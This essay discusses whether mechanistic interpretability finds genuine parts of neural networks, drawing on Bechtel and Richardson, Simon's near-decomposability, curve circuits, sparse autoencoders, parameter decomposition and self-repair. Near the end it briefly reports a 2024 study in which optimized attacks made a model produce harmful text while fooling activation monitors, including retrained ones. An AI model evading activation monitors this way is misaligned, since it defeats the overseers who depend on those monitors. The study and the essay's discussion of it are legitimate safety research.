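Researchers have to pick out a part of a network before they can test whether it belongs to a mechanism. Wang and colleagues could test GPT-2 small's attention heads one by one because the model's designers had already divided each layer into heads. Biologists have no such ready-made division of an organism, and interpretability researchers can't rely on one if they doubt that heads or neurons are the right units.

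### From phenomenon to parts and back

Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* examines how biologists have identified the parts of living systems. In *structural decomposition*, the researcher separates physical components, for instance by spinning broken cells in a centrifuge, and then asks what each one does. In *functional decomposition*, the researcher works out which simpler operations could together produce the phenomenon, and leaves open what performs them. *Localization* connects the two by assigning an operation to a component.

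Early localizations are often simple, assigning a whole phenomenon to one component. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast turns sugar into alcohol without any living cells, and he credited the whole conversion to a single enzyme, zymase. By about 1940 biochemists had divided the conversion into a dozen reactions and found an enzyme for each, showing that the zymase in Buchner's juice was a mixture of enzymes. Their account is a complex localization, in which different components perform different operations and their organization becomes part of the explanation.

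Circuit research also moves from simple to complex localization. Calling one attention head "the name mover" because it copies the answer is a simple localization, and Wang and colleagues' division of heads into seven classes is a complex one.

*Recomposition* means putting the parts back together to see whether they produce the phenomenon, as biochemists do when they mix purified enzymes with sugar. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) describe all three as activities that scientists repeat and combine, refining their hypotheses about the components each time.

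### The quarter-neuron

This account covers what researchers should do with parts, but not which parts they should choose. Franklin-Hall raises this objection in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, using a deliberately silly model of a nerve cell. The model divides the cell into four equal lengths, from the end that receives transmitter to the end that releases it. Incoming transmitter changes the state of the first part, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth part changes and the cell releases its own transmitter. The model describes organized parts and true causal relations, but physiologists would not accept it as an explanation.

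Craver writes that real components should be detectable with independent instruments, usable for changing other things, present under normal conditions, and stable in their properties. These requirements might exclude chunks such as quarter-neurons, but Franklin-Hall argues that quarter-neurons meet all of them. For example, an electron micrograph records how dense the material is at each point, and the scientist decides which regions to treat as one thing.

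Stability looks like a more promising criterion, but the chunks meet it if any stable property is enough. If components must be as stable as possible, only the particles of fundamental physics qualify, which mechanists don't want. An intermediate rule would require a part's relevant properties to hold under all the conditions where the whole cell's behaviour holds. The chunks meet this rule too, because their only relevant property is how each one passes the signal along.

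Mutual manipulability doesn't exclude the chunks either. Changing a chunk changes whether the cell releases transmitter, and exposing the cell to transmitter changes every chunk. Franklin-Hall points out that if mechanists say the good parts are the ones scientists accept, they are reporting scientific practice without explaining it.

One can do the same to GPT-2 small by dividing its 12 layers into four blocks of three. Ablating any block changes the answer, and changing the prompt changes what every block passes on. This description is accurate but doesn't explain why the model answers "Mary". The complaint therefore seems right about Craver's tests, which can rule out a part that makes no difference but can't choose between two divisions whose parts all make a difference.

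### The curve detectors

The best-known attempt to divide a network into parts began with the ten curve-detecting neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1. Each seems to respond to curves at a different orientation. *Curve Detectors*, an article in the *Distill* Circuits thread, reports how the researchers established this.

The researchers first used feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. The resulting images always showed curves, even when the program also had to make them differ from one another. To see how one of the ten neurons behaves on ordinary photographs, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded. Its strong responses were to curves. The neuron responds in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak responses were to images with no obvious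 curve. Weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its activity.

Many of the photographs that excited this neuron most were of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The researchers therefore drew curves, which raised its response to as much as 24 standard deviations above average. Filling the shapes in or colouring them made little difference. But barely visible changes to a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations, so these neurons are less reliable than their label suggests.

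Up to this point the localization was simple, with one neuron for each orientation of curve. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) made it complex by tracing the curve neurons back through the line and edge detectors that feed them. A line detector excites a curve detector at positions where the line would lie along the curve.

A simplified detector for arch-shaped curves shows what the arrangement contributes. It adds 1 for a rising line on the left, 1 for a flat line in the middle and 1 for a falling line on the right, and subtracts 1 for each side where the line slopes the opposite way. It then subtracts 2 from the total and changes any negative result to zero.

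| Shape | Left | Middle | Right | Total after subtracting 2 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| flat line | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| valley | −1 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

Swapping the left and right connections would turn the arch detector into a valley detector made of the same parts.

The circuit has about 50,000 parameters in five layers, but many of its neurons are rotated copies of one another, so the researchers could describe the whole circuit in a few sentences. One of them then built a copy by hand from this description, and its responses to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations were close to those of the original neurons.

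### How severe was the test?

Kästner and Crook regard the hand-built copy as a severe test, a concept they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the data and would very probably have fit less well if it were false. They think the copy matches the original closely enough to justify confidence in the researchers' account of how the curve circuit works.

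The test was severe for the hypothesis that combining lines in this way is enough to detect curves, because a vague or mistaken description would probably not have produced working weights. It was less severe for the hypothesis that InceptionV1 itself detects curves this way. Any good detector of oriented curves would respond most to its preferred orientation and less as the curve turns away from it, so a rival algorithm could also have matched InceptionV1's responses.

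The evidence against rival explanations comes mainly from the original weights, where Cammarata and colleagues found the pattern before anyone copied it. The copy adds evidence that this arrangement is enough to produce the behavior. The evidence would be stronger if the copy also reproduced the natural neurons' quirks, such as their sensitivity to tiny changes, without being designed to.

The artificial curve detectors also lacked the natural ones' robustness to changes in colour and texture. Recomposition doesn't answer Franklin-Hall's objection either. Assembling a network from well-described neurons shows that neurons are adequate parts for this task, but not that no other division would have worked. One could also rebuild a nerve cell from four chunks if one specified exactly how each chunk passes on the signal.

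Kästner and Crook use the curve circuit in arguing that researchers should study a trained network as biologists study an organism, coordinating decomposition, localization and experiments to find its functional organization. Most research on explainable AI, they say, follows a divide-and-conquer strategy instead, in which researchers develop many methods and match each one to a situation. One method might show which words or pixels most influenced a decision. Such methods can help someone challenge that decision, but the results don't add up to an account of how the whole system works, which regulators and engineers need to anticipate its behavior in new situations.

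Kästner and Crook illustrate the benefit with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When an apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck on it, CLIP classified it as a phone. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the error easy to understand. This is a good reason to look inside a network, but it supports only part of the argument, because a few neurons explained the error without an account of the whole model. The curve circuit, which the paper calls a proof of principle, likewise covers ten neurons and their inputs. They admit that such work takes far more time and money than applying ready-made methods, and may be worth it only where the stakes are high.

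### Why neurons were not enough

The curve detectors were a favourable case because each has a single describable job. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond about equally to unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Represent three features by three directions of length 1, at angles of 120 degrees:

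$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If only the first feature is active, the two neurons have the values (1, 0). Measuring along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. If the next layer turns negative values into zero, it correctly recovers 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are active together, the measurements are ½, ½ and −1, so the next layer recovers each active feature at half its strength. The scheme therefore works well when features are rarely active together. However, the first neuron's value changes with all three features, so anyone who examined that neuron alone would find it polysemantic.

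The gain is much larger in high-dimensional spaces, which have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks trained on sparse data learn such arrangements.

Superposition affects even the curve detectors. The ten neurons in 3b leave gaps in the range of orientations. *Curve Detectors* partly attributes these gaps to other neurons that respond to two curves at once. Gorton (2024) looked for features rather than neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 and found additional curve detectors that filled such gaps. Some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable also helped represent interpretable features. Studying individual neurons had identified real parts of the curve family, but not all of them.

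### Sparse autoencoders

Gorton's tool was the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list, called a dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(h-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, with length 1, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the directions, the matrix $W$ and the offsets $b$ and $c$ to minimize

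$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second penalizes activating many features at once or activating them strongly. The number λ sets the balance between them. Neither term measures what the larger network does with the activation.

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They extracted more than 4,000 features from these neurons, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. People found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Many researchers concluded that the method could undo superposition.

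Later work has been less encouraging. Bricken and colleagues had already seen *feature splitting*, in which a longer dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones, and nothing in the method determines when to stop. In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues showed that features in a large dictionary could often be broken down further. A feature for Einstein, for instance, decomposed into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, differing only in their random starting points, and found that only about 30% of the features recurred. The same year, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that simple probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and they gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

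Researchers still use the tool in 2026, including on the two-name task, but the claim that its features are *the* parts of a network has weakened.

The objective can produce the wrong parts. Suppose a network represents "red" and "square" along perpendicular directions, and later layers use each separately. Half of the inputs are red squares, a quarter are red but not square, and a quarter are square but not red. A dictionary with one feature for each property incurs a penalty of 2 on a red square and 1 on the others, an average of 1.5. Adding a third feature for "red square", pointing halfway between the two directions, lets the dictionary rebuild a red square from that feature alone at strength √2, or about 1.41, which lowers the average penalty to 1.21. Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly, so the one with the "red square" feature scores better on the objective, although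 no part of the network uses "red square" as a separate category.

### Dividing up the weights

Autoencoders divide a network's activations into parts. Since 2025, some researchers have tried to divide its weights instead, reasoning that the weights store what the network learns in training. On this approach, the weights should be a sum of components, only a few of which matter for any given input.

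*Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* was the first method of this kind. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), it trains components, each as large as the whole network, to add up to the original weights, and then runs only those that contribute most to each output. The method needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced its huge components with small ones and reported that this recovered the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately. A related proposal, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, looks for directions in the weights that can reconstruct the network's gradients, which measure how its output would shift if each weight changed slightly.

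Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a successor, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$, called a subcomponent, reads from one direction, $v_c$, and writes to another, $u_c$. The remainder Δ makes the sum exactly equal the original matrix, and a penalty keeps Δ small. For every token, a second network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance $g_c$, between 0 and 1. The researchers multiply each subcomponent by any number between $g_c$ and 1, and the output should barely change. They can therefore remove all or part of an unimportant subcomponent but have to keep an important one whole.

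Training also penalizes importance, so that few subcomponents are necessary for any token. It uses some random ablations and searches for others that do the most damage. The search is included because the effects of different parts can cancel out. If A adds 3 to a score and B subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes only the pair would count neither as important. Removing A alone lowers the score by 3, and this method counts both as important. The requirement resembles Wang and colleagues' completeness test, but here it helps determine the parts instead of evaluating them afterwards.

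The trained decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, and an average of 205 mattered for each token. Subcomponents in attention layers typically spanned several heads. The researchers could also use what they had learned to change the model's predictions about emotions by editing its weights.

### Parts of the network or parts of the method?

For any of these methods, one can ask whether it finds parts the network uses or parts that suit its objective.

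| Method | Parts | What it optimizes | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting neurons | neurons and families of neurons | nothing; researchers interpret responses and weights | many neurons have no single job |
| Sparse autoencoders | directions in the activations | rebuilding activations from few features | features change with dictionary size and random start |
| Attribution-based parameter decomposition | components as large as the network | rebuilding the output from the components that contribute most | sensitive to its settings |
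| Adversarial parameter decomposition | small pieces of weight matrices | keeping the output stable when unimportant pieces are ablated | the pieces depend on the penalties and the data |

Parameter decomposition has an advantage built into it. Since its pieces add up to the actual weights, removing one changes the original network, whereas an autoencoder's features belong to a second network that only approximates the activations. But many different sets of pieces add up to the same weights. Take a matrix that leaves every two-number input unchanged:

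$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first division needs only one piece per input, while the second needs two. If the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second division needs only one piece per input, while the first needs two. The weights are the same in both cases, so the parts the method chooses would depend on the data.

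This dependence is not a flaw in itself, since a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon. The criterion also offers an answer to Franklin-Hall that Craver's tests do not. It counts parts as good when a few of them are enough to account for each case. The four-block division of GPT-2 small fails because every block matters on every prompt.

But the criterion doesn't settle every choice. Bushnaq and colleagues saw evidence that some subcomponents had two unrelated functions, depending on whether their input was positive or negative, and added a penalty to separate them. They say they are not confident that this penalty, or any of their others, is the best choice. A different penalty would have produced somewhat different parts, and one reason to prefer these is that people can interpret them.

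Agreement between methods with different objectives is better evidence than success on either objective. He and colleagues' attention units and the subcomponents here come from different procedures on different models, and both include units spread over several heads. This shared result is hard to attribute to either objective alone, though the methods give different results for how common such units are.

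Williams and colleagues don't expect a network to have a single correct division. They argue that researchers treat feature splitting as an anomaly only on the assumption that one exists. Without that assumption, a researcher can choose coarse or fine features to suit the purpose. This is good advice about dictionaries of different sizes. It helps less with autoencoders that differ only in their random starting points, because those are attempts at the same description on the same scale. When most of their features don't recur from one run to the next, the extra variety serves no purpose.

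Williams and colleagues' practical standard, which includes successful prediction and intervention, can still separate good parts from bad ones. In the invented example, someone who trusts the "red square" feature would expect removing it to affect only red squares. If later layers respond to redness separately, removing the feature from a red square would also remove the information that it is red, but would not affect red circles. Testing what the later layers respond to would show that the network has no separate part for red squares. DeepMind applied the same standard to a practical purpose when it compared autoencoders with probes, and the autoencoders did worse.

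Parameter decomposition has so far passed some tests of this kind and failed others. With all its subcomponents running and the remainders removed, the model of Bushnaq and colleagues predicts text about as well as the original did after 82% of its training. This falls to 27% when random amounts of the unimportant subcomponents are missing, and to between 8% and 12% when only the important ones run. When a search was used to find damaging ablations, the outputs were still partly sensible after 20 steps but bore almost no relation to the original's after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete resistance to such attacks would be desirable. But their objective assumes that a network uses few of its parts at a time, and under that assumption these losses measure how much of the model's behaviour this division fails to capture.

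## Do trained networks have parts that work nearly independently?

Researchers who divide a network into parts hope to learn what each part does before they understand the whole. They can do this only if the parts don't depend too heavily on one another. Herbert Simon called systems that meet this condition *nearly decomposable*.

### Simon's building

Simon's 1962 example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Inside, thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room even out in a few hours, while the rooms take days to even out.

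Take a building with two rooms, A and B, and two cubicles in each. Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles $i$ and $j$ for each degree of difference. The rate is 1 per hour for cubicles in the same room and a smaller number, ε, for cubicles in different rooms. Simon called a matrix of such rates nearly decomposable if all the large entries lie in square blocks along the diagonal. The first matrix below, with ε = 0.01, meets the condition, and the second, with ε = 0.5, does not:

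$$\left(\begin{array}{cc|cc}-&1&0.01&0.01\\1&-&0.01&0.01\\\hline 0.01&0.01&-&1\\0.01&0.01&1&-\end{array}\right)\qquad\left(\begin{array}{cc|cc}-&1&0.5&0.5\\1&-&0.5&0.5\\\hline 0.5&0.5&-&1\\0.5&0.5&1&-\end{array}\right)$$

The temperature of each cubicle changes according to

$$\frac{dT_i}{dt}=\sum_j r_{ij}\,(T_j-T_i)$$

A difference within a room shrinks at a rate of 2 + 2ε per hour, and the difference between the rooms' averages at 4ε per hour. With weak coupling, the difference within a room halves in about 21 minutes and the difference between the rooms in about 17 hours. With strong coupling, they halve in about 14 and 21 minutes, so neither room evens out internally well before the two rooms equalize.

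| Cubicle | Temperature at the start | After an hour, no heat passing between rooms | After an hour, weak coupling | After an hour, strong coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30 | 25.7 | 25.3 | 16.6 |
| A2 | 20 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 16.1 |
| B1 | 10 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 13.9 |
| B2 | 0 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 13.4 |

An engineer who studied room A as if room B didn't exist would predict 25.7 degrees for cubicle A1. That is wrong by 0.4 degrees in the weakly coupled building and by 9.1 degrees in the strongly coupled one.

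Simon generalized two properties from cases like the weakly coupled building. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. In the building, this means one thermometer per room is enough after a couple of hours.

A transformer doesn't settle towards an equilibrium, so it has no exact counterparts to the short and long run. But researchers can still compare the strength of interactions within groups of components to the strength of those between groups. They can measure interaction by the size of the weights that connect two components, or by how much the effect of ablating one depends on the other, and these measures can give conflicting results.

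Simon also argued that complex systems will usually be nearly decomposable. A watchmaker who builds a thousand-part watch from stable subassemblies of ten parts loses little work when he is interrupted, but one who has to fit all thousand parts together at once loses all his work on that watch. Evolution should likewise produce complex things faster if it can build them from stable pieces.

The argument gives little reason to expect the same of neural networks, because ordinary training adjusts all of a network's weights together and no part has to be stable before the others exist. The argument is incomplete even for organisms. Richard Levins and William Wimsatt pointed out that parts that evolve together adapt to one another, so a system may become less decomposable over time.

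Simon also warned that any important complex systems without this structure may largely escape our observation and understanding. Interpretability researchers face the same selection effect, because they can publish only the circuits that were separable enough to find.

### Why mechanists want separable parts

In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson turned Simon's condition into a scale that grades systems by how much a part's behaviour depends on the part itself and how much on the organization around it.

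| Grade | What determines how a part behaves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregative | the part alone, and its arrangement hardly matters to the whole | roughly, the movement of a herd |
| Nearly decomposable | mostly the part itself, given its inputs | baboons, which forage in groups but can forage alone |
| Minimally decomposable | largely the organization, through feedback and mutual correction | flowers and insects that cannot live without each other |
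| Non-decomposable | the whole, so that no part has a function of its own | the limiting case |

Localization makes sense only if one can describe a part's operation without describing everything else. Bechtel and Richardson therefore hold that decomposition and localization assume at least near-decomposability. They treat this as a working assumption that may turn out false, and think researchers often learn more when it does, because they discover interactions they had overlooked.

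The other reason is practical. Bechtel and Richardson take an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who wanted to predict how the genes in a population change over time. If genes at different sites on the chromosomes are inherited independently, one can track each site separately, and the number of quantities to track grows in proportion to the number of sites. If they are linked, one has to track combinations of variants, and ten sites with two variants each have 1,024 combinations.

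Describing how GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads affect an answer would take 144 ablations if the heads contributed independently, but about 2 × 10⁴³, one for every subset of heads, if they could interact in any way.

### The argument from complexity

Some philosophers think that many biological systems fall too low on this scale for mechanistic explanation. Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that some explanations in systems neuroscience violate both. Mechanists would then have to stretch their account to cover these explanations or accept them as counterexamples. A follow-up chapter under the same title argues that the failures are not an artefact of the network models neuroscientists use, but occur because what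 a part of a complex biological system does depends on its context and because the whole constrains its parts.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott apply a similar argument to AI. They describe large models as complex systems, with weak nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain what someone does by adding up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise start with higher-level properties.

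These examples are better evidence for choosing larger parts than for giving up on parts. Meteorologists explain storms by fronts and pressure systems. On Simon's account, they can ignore individual molecules because the molecules in a small volume of air interact so much more with one another than with distant ones that averages such as temperature and pressure are enough.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that stand for concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or suppress those patterns. The researchers who introduced the method also presented it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. But Kästner and Crook count it as a form of mechanistic interpretability, because they don't think a mechanism's parts have to be neurons or circuits.

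Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from size. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and if someone could describe its behaviour in a paragraph, it should have been possible to build a far smaller model. This is a persuasive argument against explaining a whole model briefly, but not against explaining one phenomenon briefly, since a few sentences were enough for the curve circuit.

Their point about edge cases is harder to answer. Any short description leaves out exceptions, which are often where a system is dangerous. Even the hand-built copy of the curve circuit was less robust than the original to changes in colour and texture.

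In the 2026 conference paper *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, Stein turns the argument into a dilemma. If systems with a complex enough structure resist decomposition, and neural networks appear to have such a structure, then either networks are less complex than they look or interpretability research doesn't provide mechanistic explanations. Stein argues that empirical evidence counts against the first option, and uses case studies of central results to support the second.

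The dilemma depends on how much decomposability a mechanistic explanation needs. None of the standard definitions of a mechanism mentions near-decomposability. They require organized entities and activities, and the strongly coupled building has both. Its cubicles exchange heat at known rates, which explain every temperature in the table. But because the coupling is strong, we can't treat a room as a unit. We don't need to with only four cubicles, but we couldn't understand billions of weights without grouping them into larger units. Near-decomposability therefore seems to matter less for whether a network *contains* a mechanism than for whether anyone can find and understand it.

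### Decomposable enough?

Kästner and Crook consider the objection that neural networks cannot be decomposed. They grant that functions may not map neatly onto neurons or layers, but reply that decomposability is a matter of degree. Only a serious attempt to decompose a given network can show how decomposable it is, and how easily. They think work such as that on the curve circuit already suggests that networks are decomposable enough for the approach to be useful.

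This seems right, but it leaves open what would count as failure. Researchers can nearly always find some component that behaves tidily, and Simon's warning about what escapes observation applies to any list of successes, so the reply needs support from measurements that could have counted against it.

In *Getting over Atomism* (2021), Daniel Burnston questions whether a system's complexity implies that it can't be decomposed. He distinguishes *atomism*, which requires that we can say what a part does with minimal reference to the system around it, from *contextualism*, which allows a part to do different things in different contexts as long as it has a definite function in each. Burnston agrees that the interactions Silberstein and Chemero point to refute atomism, but argues that they don't refute contextualism, because we can still divide the system into parts and functions within any one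 context.

Successor heads are a good example in networks, because describing their function requires saying what kind of text the model is processing.

Contextualism becomes less useful as the number of contexts grows. If a head had a different function for every prompt, a list of its functions would be as long as a list of its outputs and would not help predict the next output. The usefulness of contextualism therefore depends on how many prompts each context covers. Results so far vary. Franco and colleagues traced the two-name task and found only two contexts in GPT-2 small but several in Pythia-160M.

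In *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation* (2015), Carlos Zednik argues that decomposition and localization are only two strategies for narrowing down the possible mechanisms, and that scientists now have others. On his view, scientists can abandon both and still search for mechanisms, though critics often assume they can't.

One of his examples is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which steers towards the source of a chemical by sweeping its head from side to side. Biologists have mapped the worm's 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 connections, but the map doesn't show which of them do the steering. Eduardo Izquierdo and Shawn Lockery (2010) found a possible mechanism by simulation rather than by isolating more neurons through ablation. They simulated a worm's body, controlled it with a small circuit of sensory and motor neurons, and used an evolutionary algorithm to find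 connection strengths that made the simulated worm steer.

Interpretability researchers also use computer searches, for example to find circuits or divide up weights, so Zednik's point applies to them. But Izquierdo and Lockery's model left out the neurons between the sensory and motor neurons, and the parts that remained had distinct jobs from the start. The example shows that one can look for a mechanism without taking the system apart, but not that people could understand a mechanism whose parts have no separable jobs.

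### Clusters in the weights

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares near-decomposability to community structure in networks, where some groups of nodes have many links among themselves and few to the rest. Daniel Filan and colleagues used this idea in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). They treated each neuron as a node and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a link, and used an algorithm to divide the neurons into groups. They scored the division by its normalized cut:

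$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_k \frac{\text{links from group } k \text{ to other groups}}{\text{all links of the neurons in group } k}$$

A low score means the groups are nearly separate. Dividing the building above into its two rooms gives a score of 0.04 with weak coupling and 1.0 with strong coupling. If all the walls were equally thin, so that there were no real rooms, the score would be 1.33.

Filan and colleagues found that training usually made networks more clusterable than they were with their random starting weights. That might happen only because training makes a few weights much larger than the others, so the researchers also compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. The trained networks were often, but not always, more clusterable than the shuffled copies.

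A group of strongly connected neurons need not have a distinct function. In follow-up work, Shlomi Hod and colleagues tested whether the groups mattered to the network's performance and whether the neurons in a group responded to similar features of the input. The algorithm identified meaningful groups by both measures, even when it used only the weights.

Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2021) froze a trained network and searched for the smallest set of weights that could still perform one operation. A network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers used largely different weights for each pair, so it had learned addition twice. Its parts were separate, but they didn't correspond to the operations a person would use to describe the task.

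More recently, Satvik Golechha and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability*, applied a similar clustering method to pretrained models and described the resulting groups as highly enmeshed. This is compatible with the 2021 result. Filan and colleagues showed that trained networks have more structure than chance would produce, while Simon's condition requires the links between groups to be weak. Similarly, the strongly coupled building scores better than a building without rooms (1.0 against 1.33), but its rooms are still not nearly independent.

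Transformer weights provide some evidence of weaker coupling. Most pairs of attention heads in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model had low composition scores, though the model was tiny.

### Networks that repair themselves

Ablation measures effects directly, but Bechtel and Richardson explain why it can mislead. If a system stays steady when disturbed, ablating a part won't show what that part contributes. Ablation can also suggest a function that a part doesn't have. The psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that removing a resistor may make a radio hum, but this doesn't mean the resistor's function is to suppress hum.

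When two heads, A and B, do the same job, ablating either one alone costs nothing. If ablating both lowers the margin for the right answer by 4, and Δ stands for the drop in the margin, the interaction between the two heads is

$$I_{AB}=\Delta_{AB}-\Delta_A-\Delta_B = 4-0-0=4$$

If their effects added up, the interaction would be 0. Two heads in the same layer can interact this strongly even though neither feeds into the other, so the weights between them would show no link.

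The name movers in GPT-2 small and their backup heads interact in this way. Dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, encourages backups, but it is not necessary for this behaviour. Thomas McGrath and colleagues also found it in a language model that DeepMind had trained without dropout.

Their paper, *The Hydra Effect* (2023), examines how a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters recalls facts. They compared a layer's direct effect, meaning what it adds to the score of the right answer by itself, with the total effect of removing it and letting the later layers respond. Some layers had a large direct effect and a small total effect. The share that the network recovers is

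$$\text{compensation}=1-\frac{\text{total effect}}{\text{direct effect}}$$

For example, if a layer adds 2 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.6, the compensation is 70%, which was about the typical value. McGrath and colleagues traced the compensation to later attention layers, which took over part of the work, and to late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer but lowered it less after the removal.

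They also reported that the layers are fairly loosely coupled, because removing one changed only a few later layers. The experiments therefore found strong interactions between some layers and weak interactions between most, which roughly meets Simon's condition if layers that compensate for each other count as one group. Hendrycks and Hiscott remark that models largely keep their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, and infer that individual components tell us little. But models would also keep their behaviour if most layers hardly depended on the one removed.

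In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda extended the study of self-repair from single tasks to the kind of text the models were trained on, and from whole layers to individual heads. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was imperfect, and it varied so much between prompts that the network sometimes overcorrected.

When a head was removed, layer normalisation restored up to 30% of its direct effect. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by roughly its own length before the model calculates its final scores. Suppose the head contributes 3 to the stream and all the other components together contribute 4 at right angles to it, so the stream has length 5. If each unit of either contribution adds equally to the score of the right answer, the score is (3 + 4)/5 = 1.4. Without the head, the stream has length 4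 and the score is 4/4 = 1, whereas it would be 4/5 = 0.8 if the divisor were still 5. The score therefore falls by 0.4 instead of 0.6, a third less than expected, even though no other component has changed what it does.

Head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, is another source of self-repair. Callum McDougall and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that it has one main role on all kinds of text. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, the head lowers that word's score. This explained 76.9% of the head's effect. Ablating a name mover does less damage than expected partly because the head then suppresses less, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair on the two-name task.

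Bechtel and Richardson allow the parts of a decomposable system to depend on one another's outputs, as long as each part has its own function. Head 10.7 meets this condition because it applies the same rule before and after the ablation, and only its input changes. The backup name movers are a harder case, since most of them do little copying until other heads are ablated. If researchers can also find a single rule that covers both their idle and active states, the two-name circuit will be more decomposable than its reaction to ablation suggests.

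Researchers have continued to find redundancy. Makou and colleagues (2026), for instance, attributed the differences between their copying circuits to redundant routes.

Some go further and argue from self-repair that a network can produce the same behaviour in so many ways that it is a mistake to attribute the behaviour to any particular parts. In a 2024 experiment that supports this view, Luke Bailey and colleagues optimized attacks that made a model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless to monitoring tools. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of them. When the researchers retrained the monitor after each attack, new attacks kept defeating it for more than 70 rounds.

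This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to detect or prevent a behaviour by watching one set of components, but it is a weaker objection to mechanistic explanation. A mouse can die in a spring trap or a glue trap, and each death has a mechanism. Similarly, each run of a network has its own sequence of activations, and researchers can ask which components were responsible on that run. They cannot assume that the same components were responsible on other runs. Bailey and colleagues also searched for unusual activations, so their results show what a network can do under attack, not how varied its computations are on ordinary text.

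Self-repair therefore supports Stein's view that networks are hard to decompose, at least if heads or layers are the parts. It gives less support to the conclusion that interpretability research fails to provide mechanistic explanations. The account of head 10.7 identifies a part, what it does, and how its place after the name movers makes ablation less damaging. This satisfies Machamer, Darden and Craver's definition even though the parts interact. Mechanists should worry more about circuits found by ablating one component at a time and reporting the drop, because this method can miss heads that matter in a network with strong interactions.

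### Training networks to come apart

All of these results come from networks trained only to perform well. Researchers can also reward a network during training for having separable parts. Filan and colleagues did this in 2021 and made multilayer perceptrons more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. Golechha and colleagues added a penalty for connections between groups of neurons. They report that this led to smaller circuits with less overlap in models including image classifiers, small transformers that add numbers, and language models.

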